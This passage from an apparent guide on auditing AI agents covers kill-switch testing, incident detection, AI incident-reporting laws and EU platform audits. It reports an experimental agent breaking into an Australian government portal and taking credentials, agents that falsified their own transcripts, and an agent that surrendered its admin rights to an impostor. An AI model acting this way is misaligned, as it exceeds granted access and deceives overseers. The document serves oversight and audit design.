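The auditor should begin in the test environment with all 200 refund agents at work. One should have passed a task to a sub-agent, another should have scheduled a refund for an hour later, and the queue should hold several hundred refunds. The test then has six steps:

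1. An employee without authority tries to press the switch and should fail. An authorised employee then presses it.
2. The auditor records the time between the press and the last action that takes effect.
3. The auditor checks the sub-agent and the queue, and waits until the scheduled refund is due.
4. The auditor tries every credential that the agents held or passed on.
5. The firm lists all the work that the stop left unfinished.
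6. An authorised employee restarts the agents, and the auditor checks that they neither repeat nor lose any of that work.

The first step is to test whether the right people, and only they, can use the switch. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative rights to a stranger who had only copied its owner's display name. Too much restriction is also dangerous, because the person who first sees a hazard, such as a worker in a chemical plant, may have no power to stop the process. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge order one. Stopping refunds for an hour does little harm, so the payments firm could let every supervisor halt the agents but require a manager to restart them.

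For the second step, the auditor should take the time of the last payment from the bank's ledger, since the agents' own log may omit a late payment.

Steps three and four are necessary because the usual signs of a successful stop prove less than they seem to. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out what each sign establishes:

| Sign that the agent has stopped | What it proves | What could still happen at the payments firm |
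|---|---|---|
| The system confirms the cancellation | It received the request or tried to carry it out | A sub-agent continues with its part of the task |
| The agent's program closes | That one program has ended | The bank processes refunds already in its queue |
| The firm revokes the agent's credential | The issuer no longer accepts that credential | Another credential, created from the first, still works |

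In a small set of simulated shutdowns, Zhu and Wang found that neither cancellation alone nor withdrawing the agent's authority at its source prevented an action the agent had already scheduled. The action failed only when the service carrying it out also rejected requests based on the old authority. For the refund agents, this means the bank connection itself must reject their requests after a stop.

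*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking one credential should automatically cancel every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. An auditor can test this by revoking a credential and then trying to use the ones derived from it. But some agents may also work for another department or customer under separate permission, and a switch that cuts them off completely would interrupt that legitimate work.

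If an outside supplier offers no way to inspect its queue, the auditor can't know whether a refund is still waiting there. Zhu and Wang would record the result as "indeterminate" and would not change it to a success just because time has passed. An audit report should do the same.

A list of unfinished work might include a customer whom an agent has promised a refund but not yet paid. Restarting the agent can also cause errors. Khan found that under one framework design, an agent resuming after a pause repeated actions it had taken before the pause. At the payments firm, this could pay the same customer twice, so the auditor should compare the bank's ledger before and after the restart.

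### How much can happen before the agents stop

Suppose each of the 200 agents takes six actions a minute, and the agents stop 90 seconds after somebody presses the switch:

200 agents × 6 actions a minute × 1.5 minutes = 1,800 actions

This is an upper limit, because some agents may stop sooner. In normal operation, most of these actions would be harmless steps such as looking up an order. The firm pays about two refunds a minute, so about three of the 1,800 actions would be refunds. But people use a kill switch when something has gone wrong, and if a fault made every action a refund, the agents could pay out $72,000 at the average of $40, or $900,000 at the $500 limit.

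Any delay before the press adds to the total. If staff take ten minutes to decide, the agents can take another 12,000 actions.

A limit on the rate of payments may help more than a faster switch. If the bank connection accepted at most ten refunds a minute from all the agents together, only 15 could go through in 90 seconds, worth no more than $7,500. Ten a minute is still five times the normal rate, so customers would rarely notice the limit. The auditor should test the limit along with the switch.

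### Drills without warning and without the usual operator

A planned test with an expert standing by shows that the switch works, but not that anyone would use it in an emergency. Perez gives two examples of people not using an available stop. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but do so in only about 3% of cases. At a station near Boston in February 2026, riders passed a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. The man later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the emergency buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. That is encouraging, though one case can't prove that the campaign made the difference.

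For an unannounced drill, the auditor could agree on a two-month period with one senior manager, who tells nobody else at the firm. At 3 a.m. on a Sunday in that period, the agents start sending repeated $5 refunds to accounts that the auditor controls. The auditor records when somebody notices, when they decide to stop the agents, when they press the switch and when the last refund arrives. The manager warns the bank beforehand so that it doesn't treat the payments as fraud, and stays on call to end the drill if it affects real customers.

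At least one drill should take place while the usual operator is on holiday or has been told not to answer the phone. The deputy then has to find the shutdown switch, log in and follow the written instructions alone. The auditor may discover that the deputy's password has expired, or that the instructions name a manager who has left. The deputy may also know what to do but wait for permission, for fear of being blamed for a needless stop. A firm can reduce that fear by promising in writing not to punish anyone who halts the agents in good faith.

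### How many tests are enough

If the switch works in all 300 independent trials, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time. The calculation is the same as for the log samples.

Software could run 300 trials in the test environment in a day or two. They count as independent only if one result doesn't affect the next, and they provide no evidence about conditions the auditor left out. If the auditor runs all 300 with an empty queue, the switch might still fail whenever the queue is full. The trials should therefore vary the number of agents, the length of the queue and the person pressing the switch, and include an outage at a supplier.

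Live tests are too rare to provide this kind of proof, since twelve monthly tests without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about 22%. But they can find faults that appear after the 300 trials are over. For example, an engineer might change the login system in May and unknowingly cut off the switch, and nobody would notice until the next test or emergency.

Safety engineers use a simple approximation for equipment that sits idle until someone needs it:

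probability of failure when needed ≈ λT/2

Here λ is the average number of dormant faults that appear per year, and T is the number of years between tests. An emergency at a random moment comes, on average, halfway between two tests, so a fault has had about T/2 years to appear.

Suppose a dormant fault appears once in ten years, so that λ is 0.1. With one test a year, the switch has a 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 5% chance of failing in an emergency. With monthly tests, T is 1/12 and the chance falls to about 0.4%. The formula depends on several assumptions:

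- Faults appear at random and at a constant rate.
- Each test finds every fault, and the firm repairs it immediately.
- Testing does not itself damage the switch.
- The emergency has nothing to do with the fault.
- λT is small, well below 1.

The assumption that emergencies occur independently of switch failures is doubtful for agents. A login system failure might confuse the agents and disable the switch at the same time, which would make the true risk higher. A test that only checks whether the button lights up would also miss faults in the bank connection, however often the firm repeated it.

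The rate of one fault in ten years may be optimistic too. If 1% of the payments firm's 68 yearly changes to its agents broke the switch, λ would be 0.68 a year. Monthly testing would then give a failure probability of about 2.8%. Yearly testing would give about 27%, using the exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), because λT is too large for the approximation. The firm should therefore also test the switch after any change that could affect it.

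An auditor who tests the shutdown switch once a year learns little about whether it works on other days. The firm's record of monthly tests is a better source, and should give the date and conditions of each test, who pressed the switch, when the agent took its last action, and any repairs. The auditor can compare a few entries with the bank's ledger and repeat one test. A missing month matters more than a recorded failure that the firm repaired the same day, because the failure shows that the tests can detect problems.

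### When an abrupt stop is dangerous

An AI agent that issues refunds can stop at almost any moment without hurting anyone, but cutting the power to a chemical plant may let heat and pressure build up until the plant releases toxic gas. As Perez explains, trained operators shut such plants down in a fixed order. Standards for industrial machinery likewise distinguish an immediate loss of power from a controlled stop that cuts the power only at the end.

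Some agents need a controlled stop too. If the IT contractor revokes its agent's credentials halfway through an update to an accountant's server, the server may not start in the morning. A trading agent may have bought shares but not yet made the sale meant to offset the risk. An agent that controls the refrigerators in a vaccine store may leave them at the last temperature it set. In each case, the deployer must decide in advance what a safe state is and how to reach it. The contractor's agent, for example, would start no new updates, finish or undo the current one, and only then lose its credentials.

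But a controlled stop requires the agent to behave properly for a few more minutes. If an attacker controls the agent, or the agent has begun deleting backups, the contractor should revoke its credentials at once, even if that breaks a server. The contractor needs both controlled and immediate stops, and a written rule for choosing between them so that staff don't have to debate the choice during an incident. The auditor should test both on copies of real servers, interrupting updates at several stages.

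An attacker who gains control of the shutdown switch could shut down a hospital's agents during an emergency or prevent the hospital from stopping them. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers responsible for a safe shutdown. They found it only because the malware had accidentally shut down the plant. The auditor should examine who can change the switch's settings as carefully as who can press it.

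A deployer also needs a way to carry on without its agents. If the payments firm halts all 200, about 2,700 refund requests a day will wait for a person. At one minute each, that is a day's work for six people. Unless the firm has trained those six, it will be tempted to keep its agents running until it is sure something is wrong, instead of stopping them when something merely looks wrong.

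## Checking how incidents are detected and reported

The payments firm can't stop its refund agents in time unless somebody notices their mistakes, and its bank and customers need to hear about those mistakes from the firm to protect themselves. The auditor tests whether staff notice incidents, classify them correctly, report them on time and repair the cause. Each needs a separate test, because a firm that promptly reports every incident it notices might still miss most incidents.

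### Finding incidents that nobody recorded

Suppose the firm's register lists 25 incidents for the year. The register can't reveal what staff overlooked or decided to leave out, so the auditor has to look elsewhere:

- **Logs and bank records.** Signs of trouble include several refunds on one order, repeated attempts to exceed a limit, emergency changes to permissions and payments that staff later reversed. Reversals are especially useful, because somebody must have known about the mistake.
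- **Complaints.** The auditor searches for phrases such as "still waiting for my refund", then reads a random sample of the rest, because customers describe the same fault in many ways. Few people complain about receiving too much money, so complaints mostly reveal refunds that the agents wrongly refused.
- **Staff reports.** The auditor reads repair tickets and team chats, and asks employees in private what went wrong that isn't in the register. Large developers in Illinois must also run an anonymous internal channel for certain safety employees and share its reports with directors every quarter, as Morrison Foerster explain. An auditor could compare those reports with the developer's register.

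If two of these searches are independent, their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Biologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake:

estimated total = (a × b) / c

Here a and b are the numbers of incidents each search found, and c is the number that both found. If the log search finds 40 incidents, the complaint search finds 30, and 12 appear in both, the estimate is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the searches found 58, so about 42 would still be hidden.

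The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same large incidents. It will be too high if the logs mostly reveal overpayments and the complaints mostly reveal refusals, because the two searches will then rarely find the same incidents. The auditor should therefore make a separate estimate for each kind of mistake.

For every incident, the auditor also works out the detection time, from the agent's first wrong action to when an employee learned of it. The longest times matter as much as the average, because one fault that runs for two months can do more damage than fifty that last an hour each.

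### Checking the classification, the report and the repair

The auditor should group events by cause before deciding how serious they are. Suppose a fault makes the agents send 90 customers a duplicate $60 payment, and staff close the cases as 90 separate tickets. Each ticket looks trivial, but the duplicate payments total $5,400, which is above the $5,000 threshold in the criteria proposed earlier.

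Two members of the audit team should then independently classify a sample of events, including some that the firm dismissed as harmless, without seeing the firm's labels. The auditor should also examine each case where somebody lowered the severity after the first assessment, and ask who did it and why.

To check whether a report was on time, the auditor uses the timestamps on messages and tickets to establish when the fault began, when an employee first had the relevant facts, when the firm decided to report, and when the report reached someone who could act on it. The auditor also compares the first report with what the firm learned later. Early reports often contain mistakes, which the firm should correct as soon as it finds them.

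The auditor should check that the fault was repaired, because a firm can close a ticket without fixing anything. In the double-refund case, the auditor would recreate the conditions that caused the fault in the test environment and check that the agent pays only once. They would also look for the same fault in the firm's other agents, and for new double payments in the months after the repair. If the firm's only remedy for a software fault was to remind staff to be careful, the auditor should expect the fault to return.

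### What the reporting laws require

The main AI incident-reporting laws in the United States and Europe differ in what starts the clock and how long a company has:

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description |
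| California SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Date, reasons, short description, whether it involved internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer learns of an incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Date, reasons, short description |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | No fixed list, and the first report may be incomplete |

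The EU deadlines are outer limits, and a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident. In Illinois and California, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must also warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York and the EU amended their AI laws in 2026, so companies should check the current wording before relying on these deadlines.

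The Illinois General Assembly's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers must report incidents for a year before their first audits. The act does not specify whose knowledge starts the 72-hour reporting period. If an engineer has the facts on Monday and the legal department learns them on Friday, a developer might count from Friday. An auditor should count from Monday, because otherwise a company could gain time by passing the facts along slowly.

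None of these laws would make the payments firm report a wrong refund. Other laws might still apply, since Nannini and colleagues list data protection among the rules that cover customer-service agents. If a refund agent sent one European customer's bank details to another, the firm would generally have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the mistake, unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

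### Why most agent failures fall outside the Illinois definition

Under the Illinois act, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Somebody accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, turns into actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
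- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour that a test was designed to bring out does not count.

Only the provision on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. But agents mostly cause financial losses or damage data and computer systems. If nobody was hurt, a developer would not have to report that its agent had stolen $900 million or let a thief copy its weights, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the act describes. California and New York use nearly the same definition.

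A narrow definition keeps trivial reports away from a small state agency. The EU's wider definition also includes serious harm to property or the environment and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A recruitment agent that illegally rejected women could therefore cause a reportable incident in the EU, although Article 73 covers only high-risk systems.

### The Medicare portal case

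In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an experimental model to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

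| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (still 18 June in the United States) | The agent retrieves non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
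| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began searching its records of earlier training and evaluation, which is how it found the breach. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company admits that its models accessed government websites in ways they "were not authorised to" and that it should have responded better.

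None of the four laws in the table above would have required a report. California's was already in force, but the breach caused no death or injury, nothing close to $1 billion in damage, and no known theft of the model's weights. The agent got past Services Australia's controls, but the published accounts don't describe it deceiving OpenAI. The Illinois and New York laws had not taken effect, and their definitions would not have required a report either. Article 73 would not have applied because nobody had put the experimental research model into high-risk use. The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify under the American definitions because some of the agents involved falsified their own transcripts.

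If these laws had covered the breach, OpenAI would have missed every deadline. Counting from 12 August, its email would have been 26 days late under a 72-hour rule (due 15 August) and 14 days late under a 15-day rule (due 27 August).

The report itself also had faults. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But the company's later statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). An auditor should find out when OpenAI learned this and how quickly it told Services Australia. The Illinois act allows a developer to amend its report when it learns more about an incident, but doesn't require it to.

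OpenAI sent the email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. OpenAI should have telephoned when nobody replied. An auditor could test the payments firm for the same weakness by sending a harmless warning to its public security address and timing the response. Australia's own monitoring also failed to catch the breach, and a government inquiry would examine why, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

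Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor, but the delay was itself dangerous. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about a vulnerability in a government server that the server's owner did not know it had to fix. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that attackers now exploit a newly found vulnerability within about ten hours, down from about two and a half years (HeadTopics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*).

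OpenAI's agents used three other Australian government sites as well. Its account of all four, relayed by IT-Online, shows why a company shouldn't settle the classification alone. The last column is a suggestion:

| Organisation | What OpenAI says the agents did | How an auditor might classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files | Incident |
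| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and survey totals, which may or may not have been open to the public | Suspected incident |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Used credentials supplied by a public tool, and received settings and operational logs | Suspected incident |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded apparently public statistics, and failed to get past access controls in separate attempts | Near miss |

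In the suspected incidents, only the website's owner can say what it meant to make public, so the company should tell the owner before deciding that nothing reportable happened.

### How slow detection can pay

Suppose one developer discovers a breach a day after it happens and reports it five days later. Another takes 54 days to discover a similar breach and reports it two days later. If the law requires a report within 72 hours of discovery, the first developer has broken it and the second has complied, even though the second took 50 days longer to report after the breach.

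A rule like this gives companies a reason to look less carefully, because monitoring costs money and each incident they find starts a reporting deadline they might miss. In Illinois, failing to report on time can bring the same penalty as breaking a safety framework, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill applied these penalties only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers also had to report.

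The simplest remedy would be a deadline counted from the incident itself, such as 30 days, but this would give companies a reason to stop searching once the deadline had passed. Some incidents are very hard to find, and finding one late would prove that the company had broken the law. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had less reason to search its old records.

A better standard would require developers to search for incidents. For example, a developer might have to check the records of every agent with internet access within seven days, using software to flag suspicious activity for people to review. If a competent check would have revealed an incident, the law would treat the developer as knowing about it from the seventh day. If the developer then had 72 hours to report it, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by 29 June, 73 days earlier than it did.

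Such checks would be expensive. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs, according to Information Age, so the checks would depend on software. Software misses some incidents and raises false alarms, and the auditor could measure both by planting known incidents in the records and counting how many the software finds. A smaller deployer such as the payments firm could check its most dangerous permissions every day and the rest less often.

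Reports should also state when the company first learned of the incident. The Illinois act requires the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, so the state cannot tell from the report alone whether the developer met the 72-hour deadline. With both dates, a regulator could compare detection times across companies. Security companies already track a similar figure called dwell time, which is how long attackers are inside a network before anyone notices. In Mandiant's annual reports, the median dwell time fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024.

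Australia could include such a standard in legislation its government plans to introduce in 2027. On 10 November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a new regulator could penalise companies that don't "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. The government hasn't yet set the deadline. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that companies currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. Both said they would welcome a legal duty.

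### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. The agent's failed attempts on the Institute of Health and Welfare are an example. If they had set off an alarm that automatically stopped the agent, it might never have reached the Medicare portal.

Aviation provides the best-known case for sharing such events. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning other airlines. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the aviation regulator since 1976 and now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

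Collecting near misses from AI agents could produce too many reports to handle. If the bank blocked one in every 1,000 of the payments firm's 980,000 unapproved refunds, the firm would have 980 near misses a year. Three thousand similar deployments would produce almost three million. The UK data protection regulator faced a similar problem in September 2018, a few months after Europe's 72-hour rule on data breaches took effect. It said it was receiving about 500 calls a week, and that about a third of them were unnecessary or concerned breaches below the reporting threshold.

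Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them. In the United States and Australia, the privilege against self-incrimination generally protects individuals but not companies. To address this fear, NASA's system removes names before reports are shared, and pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. Australia's government is expected to give companies some protection from penalties if they report on time, according to HeadTopics.

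Aviation's incident reporting system shows that people will admit mistakes when they have some protection. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't be used to measure how common each mistake is. AI companies may also be more reluctant than pilots to report mistakes, since an embarrassing report could help a competitor or a customer's lawyer.

A sensible rule would require a separate report only when luck or a single remaining safeguard prevented serious harm. Companies would report the rest as quarterly totals by type. The reports should go to a body other than the one that imposes penalties. Companies that report promptly should face lower penalties but still have to compensate anyone they have harmed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, as saying "it is better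 to inform, even with partial information". Companies are more likely to follow that advice if they aren't penalized for honest mistakes in early reports.

### When the auditor finds an unreported incident

The auditor should immediately tell a named senior manager about the incident in writing and record the time. If the company didn't already know, this message gives it the facts that start a deadline like the one in Illinois. The company should write and file the report itself, because an auditor who drafted it would later have to judge their own work.

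Next, the auditor establishes why nobody reported the incident. Suppose the auditor finds that the payments firm's agents sent $30,000 in refunds to a fraudster in April. If no employee noticed, the firm's detection failed. If a supervisor recorded the payments as goodwill gestures, its classification failed. If managers understood what had happened and did not report it, the auditor should treat this as a material deviation, even if the firm has recovered the money. The auditor should also recheck anything else that relies on what those managers said.

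One hidden incident may point to others, so the auditor should search the whole year's records for the same cause and the same method of closing the case. A long incident register shouldn't count against the firm by itself, because a firm that looks carefully will find more incidents. If the firm files a late report during the audit, the auditor should record the filing but still count the earlier failure to report.

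The hardest case is when a company refuses to report an incident. In Illinois, members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state, but a developer can bind its auditor to confidentiality, and the act has no express exception for reporting these incidents. The audit contract should allow the auditor to report to the authorities if the company misses its legal deadline, and immediately if somebody's life is in danger. An auditor who can't get that clause should think carefully before taking the job.

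## The audit report, its filing and its publication

After a year of tests, the payments firm's auditor has hundreds of results about the refund agents' logs, stop button and supervisors. The auditor must turn the results into conclusions that managers, a regulator and customers can act on, and deliver them before they go out of date.

### Four possible conclusions

Accountants choose among four kinds of conclusion, which would also suit the five criteria proposed for the refund agents:

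| Conclusion | What it means | What a refund auditor might write |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The firm met the criterion in every important respect | "The log was complete for at least 9,999 of every 10,000 refunds." |
| Qualified | The firm met it, apart from a problem that the auditor describes | "A person approved every refund above $500, except during ten days in March." |
| Adverse | The firm did not meet it, and the problem is too widespread to be an exception | "Queued refunds reached the bank after the 60-second limit in nine of twelve monthly tests." |
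| Unable to conclude | The auditor has too little evidence | "We could not judge the agents' refusals, because the firm had deleted the customers' messages." |

Choosing between a qualified and an adverse conclusion takes judgement. The payment-limit criterion allows no exceptions, so a strict auditor might treat ten days without a limit as a plain failure. The criteria could reduce disagreements between auditors by allowing a qualified conclusion only if the fault affected an identifiable set of refunds and the firm has fixed it.

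The auditor also grades each finding. A credential that lets the refund agents pay suppliers would be a material deviation even if no agent had ever used it, because an attacker could use it to empty the account. A supervisor's name misspelt on two approvals would be a minor deviation. The grade should depend on how much harm the fault could cause, how long it lasted and whether another control would have caught it.

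An overall grade for the whole audit is much less useful than a rating for each obligation. The best evidence comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors rate a company's compliance with each obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", as Google (2025) explains in a report on its own audit. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), only 6% of these ratings were negative in the 2025 reports, yet 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion.

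This happens because one failed obligation can make the overall opinion negative. If an audit covers 50 obligations and each has an independent 6% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95%. Auditors also disagreed about how to combine the ratings. X had no negative rating on any obligation in 2025, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the European Commission had so many investigations open. For the same reason, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. The refund auditor should therefore give one conclusion for each criterion and no overall grade.

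### What an Illinois report must contain

The Illinois General Assembly's act requires seven things in the auditor's report on a large developer:

1. **Whether the developer has "substantially complied".** The act doesn't define this phrase or provide any grades.
2. **Material deviations.** The auditor explains each one, gives the rationale for it and adds any recommendations.
3. **A detailed assessment of internal controls.** This includes whether the senior people responsible have real power, for example to delay a release.
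4. **The people who took part in the audit.** Readers can check whether the team included anyone who understands frontier models.
5. **Conflicts of interest.** The auditor describes its procedures for managing them and any that its staff have.
6. **The method and the kind of information reviewed.** This should show whether the auditor tested anything or only read documents.
7. **The lead auditor's signature.** It certifies the results and makes one person answerable for them.

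Auditors could interpret "substantially complied" differently. Suppose a developer made 40 commitments in its safety framework and kept 39, but the one it broke was a promise to test a new model for dangerous abilities before release. An auditor who counted commitments would find 97.5% compliance, while one who considered the possible harm would probably find that the developer had not substantially complied. Considering the possible harm is the better approach, and the auditor should explain the choice of approach in the section on method.

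The act doesn't require the auditor to check whether the developer fixed the previous year's faults, and the developer doesn't have to follow or respond to the recommendations. A developer could publish the same deviation with the same explanation three years in a row. The Attorney General could still seek a penalty each time if the deviation violated the act or the developer's own framework.

### When an Illinois report must appear

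Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

The enacted text sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. If a developer hires its first auditor on 1 January 2028 and receives the report on 30 June 2029, it could publish on 30 July 2029, 19 months after the audit duty began, and still meet the 30-day deadline. By then it would also have had to hire an auditor for 2029. A developer that expected unfavorable findings might also spend months disputing drafts, since the 30 days begin only when it receives "the audit report".

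The act requires the developer to "annually retain" an auditor, which refers to hiring one rather than completing the audit. The Attorney General could reasonably reply that an annual audit must still finish within about a year, because a developer can face a penalty if it fails to have an audit performed. A rule or an amendment could settle the deadline by fixing a delivery date.

The developer must keep the unredacted report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Levi and colleagues take this to mean the life of the model plus five years. On that reading, a developer that withdrew the audited model on 30 June 2030 could destroy the report after 30 June 2035. But the act refers to "a frontier model", not specifically the audited one, so a developer that always has some model on the market might have to keep every report indefinitely. The wording is also hard to apply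 to models that a developer uses only internally, because the act does not count these as deployed.

### How the EU's platform audits compare

The DSA gives companies more time to publish than Illinois does, but it requires them to respond to the auditor's findings:

| | Illinois act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publication deadline | 30 days after the developer receives the report | Three months after the company receives the report |
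| Response to the findings | None required | Within a month, a plan for carrying out the recommendations or reasons for refusing |
| Authorities' copy | Redacted | Complete |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 6% of worldwide yearly turnover |

Article 37 requires the company to respond with an audit implementation report whenever the audit opinion is not fully positive. Article 42 requires the company to publish this response along with the audit report. Both deadlines run from receipt, as in Illinois.

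Companies have published three rounds of reports, each near the end of the year, starting in 2024. The first round covered 19 services and the second covered 23. KPMG found that two more, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had published no audit report by December 2025. Between the first and second rounds, the share of negative ratings fell from 11% to 6%, and that of positive ratings rose from 72% to 79%. In the second round, platforms most often failed in their duty to tell people promptly what they had decided about content those people reported and how to challenge the decision, and 43% of the reports contained a negative rating on that duty.

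These figures may exaggerate the improvement. The three kinds of rating add up to 100% in both years, so KPMG appears to have left out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Suppose an auditor rates 100 obligations and gives 11 of them a negative rating. If the auditor reaches no conclusion on six of those 11 the following year, the negative share falls to 5 out of 94, or about 5%, even though nothing has improved. Four services were also new in the second round. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work.

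*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) states that some of the third-round reports were still missing on 1 December 2026. Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found for the second year in a row that Pornhub had not complied with its duty to protect minors. The auditor's finding in the previous round had not changed the company's policy.

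The DSA's audits will soon cover ChatGPT. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and it must comply by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. An auditor will then check each year how OpenAI handles risks such as the spread of illegal content, but would have no particular reason to examine the permissions that a business gives to an agent built on an OpenAI model.

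### What critics found in the platform audits

Auditors mostly did not judge whether the platforms' safeguards were adequate. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports on the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or elections. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG produced 17 of them. The auditors generally checked whether a company had a documented process and seldom whether it had identified the right risks. Only X received any negative conclusions on this duty.

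On the same duty, auditors reached no conclusion about the main obligations of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, because the Commission was already investigating them. An industry group that includes the three accounting firms had advised auditors to withhold a conclusion in many such cases, since the Commission might have evidence the auditors had not seen. Albert suspects the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

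The first DSA audits had large gaps. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions that EY left unaudited for Facebook and six that KPMG left unaudited for TikTok. Holznagel argues that the DSA contains no exemption allowing this, and notes that EY itself said Facebook had cooperated fully. FTI, X's auditor at the time, reached conclusions despite an open investigation, so the work was clearly possible.

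Holznagel also found that EY mostly copied the DSA's wording as its criteria and accepted Facebook's own definitions of vague terms. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. The DSA requires Facebook to offer a feed that is not based on profiling users. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on, but EY raised no objection because it had never worked out what a real choice would require. The reports did reveal some useful facts, for example that Facebook considers an answer to a complaint "timely" if it comes within 72 hours.

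X's response to its critical audit was more troubling. FTI had found that X failed to examine how its recommendation system and advertising affected systemic risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO followed the industry group's advice and gave no conclusion wherever the Commission was investigating. This may be why X had no negative ratings in 2025. Albert notes that changing auditors is legal and that other EU rules require it from time to time.

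An auditor of agents should still give a conclusion when a regulator has opened an investigation, because the regulator could use the auditor's evidence. The auditor could warn readers that this evidence may be incomplete by writing, "On the evidence we tested, the firm did not meet this criterion. The regulator may hold evidence that we have not seen." If the payments firm wants to replace its auditor after an adverse conclusion, it should have to tell the regulator why and give the new auditor the previous auditor's working papers.

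### A proposed calendar for the refund firm

The following calendar is a proposal for an audit covering all of 2027. No law requires these dates.

| Date | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2027 | Payments firm | The audit year ends, and the firm saves a copy of the agents' settings and logs |
| 14 January 2028 | Payments firm | The auditor receives the last bank records, including December refunds that the bank processed in January |
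| 25 February | Auditor | The firm receives the draft findings |
| 10 March | Payments firm | Deadline for pointing out factual errors, with evidence |
| 31 March | Auditor | The signed report goes to the firm and the regulator on the same day |
| 28 April | Payments firm | The firm files its repair plan and publishes the plan, a summary and the redacted report |
| 30 June | Payments firm | Deadline for repairing every material deviation |
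| 28 July | Auditor | The auditor retests the repairs and sends the results to the regulator |
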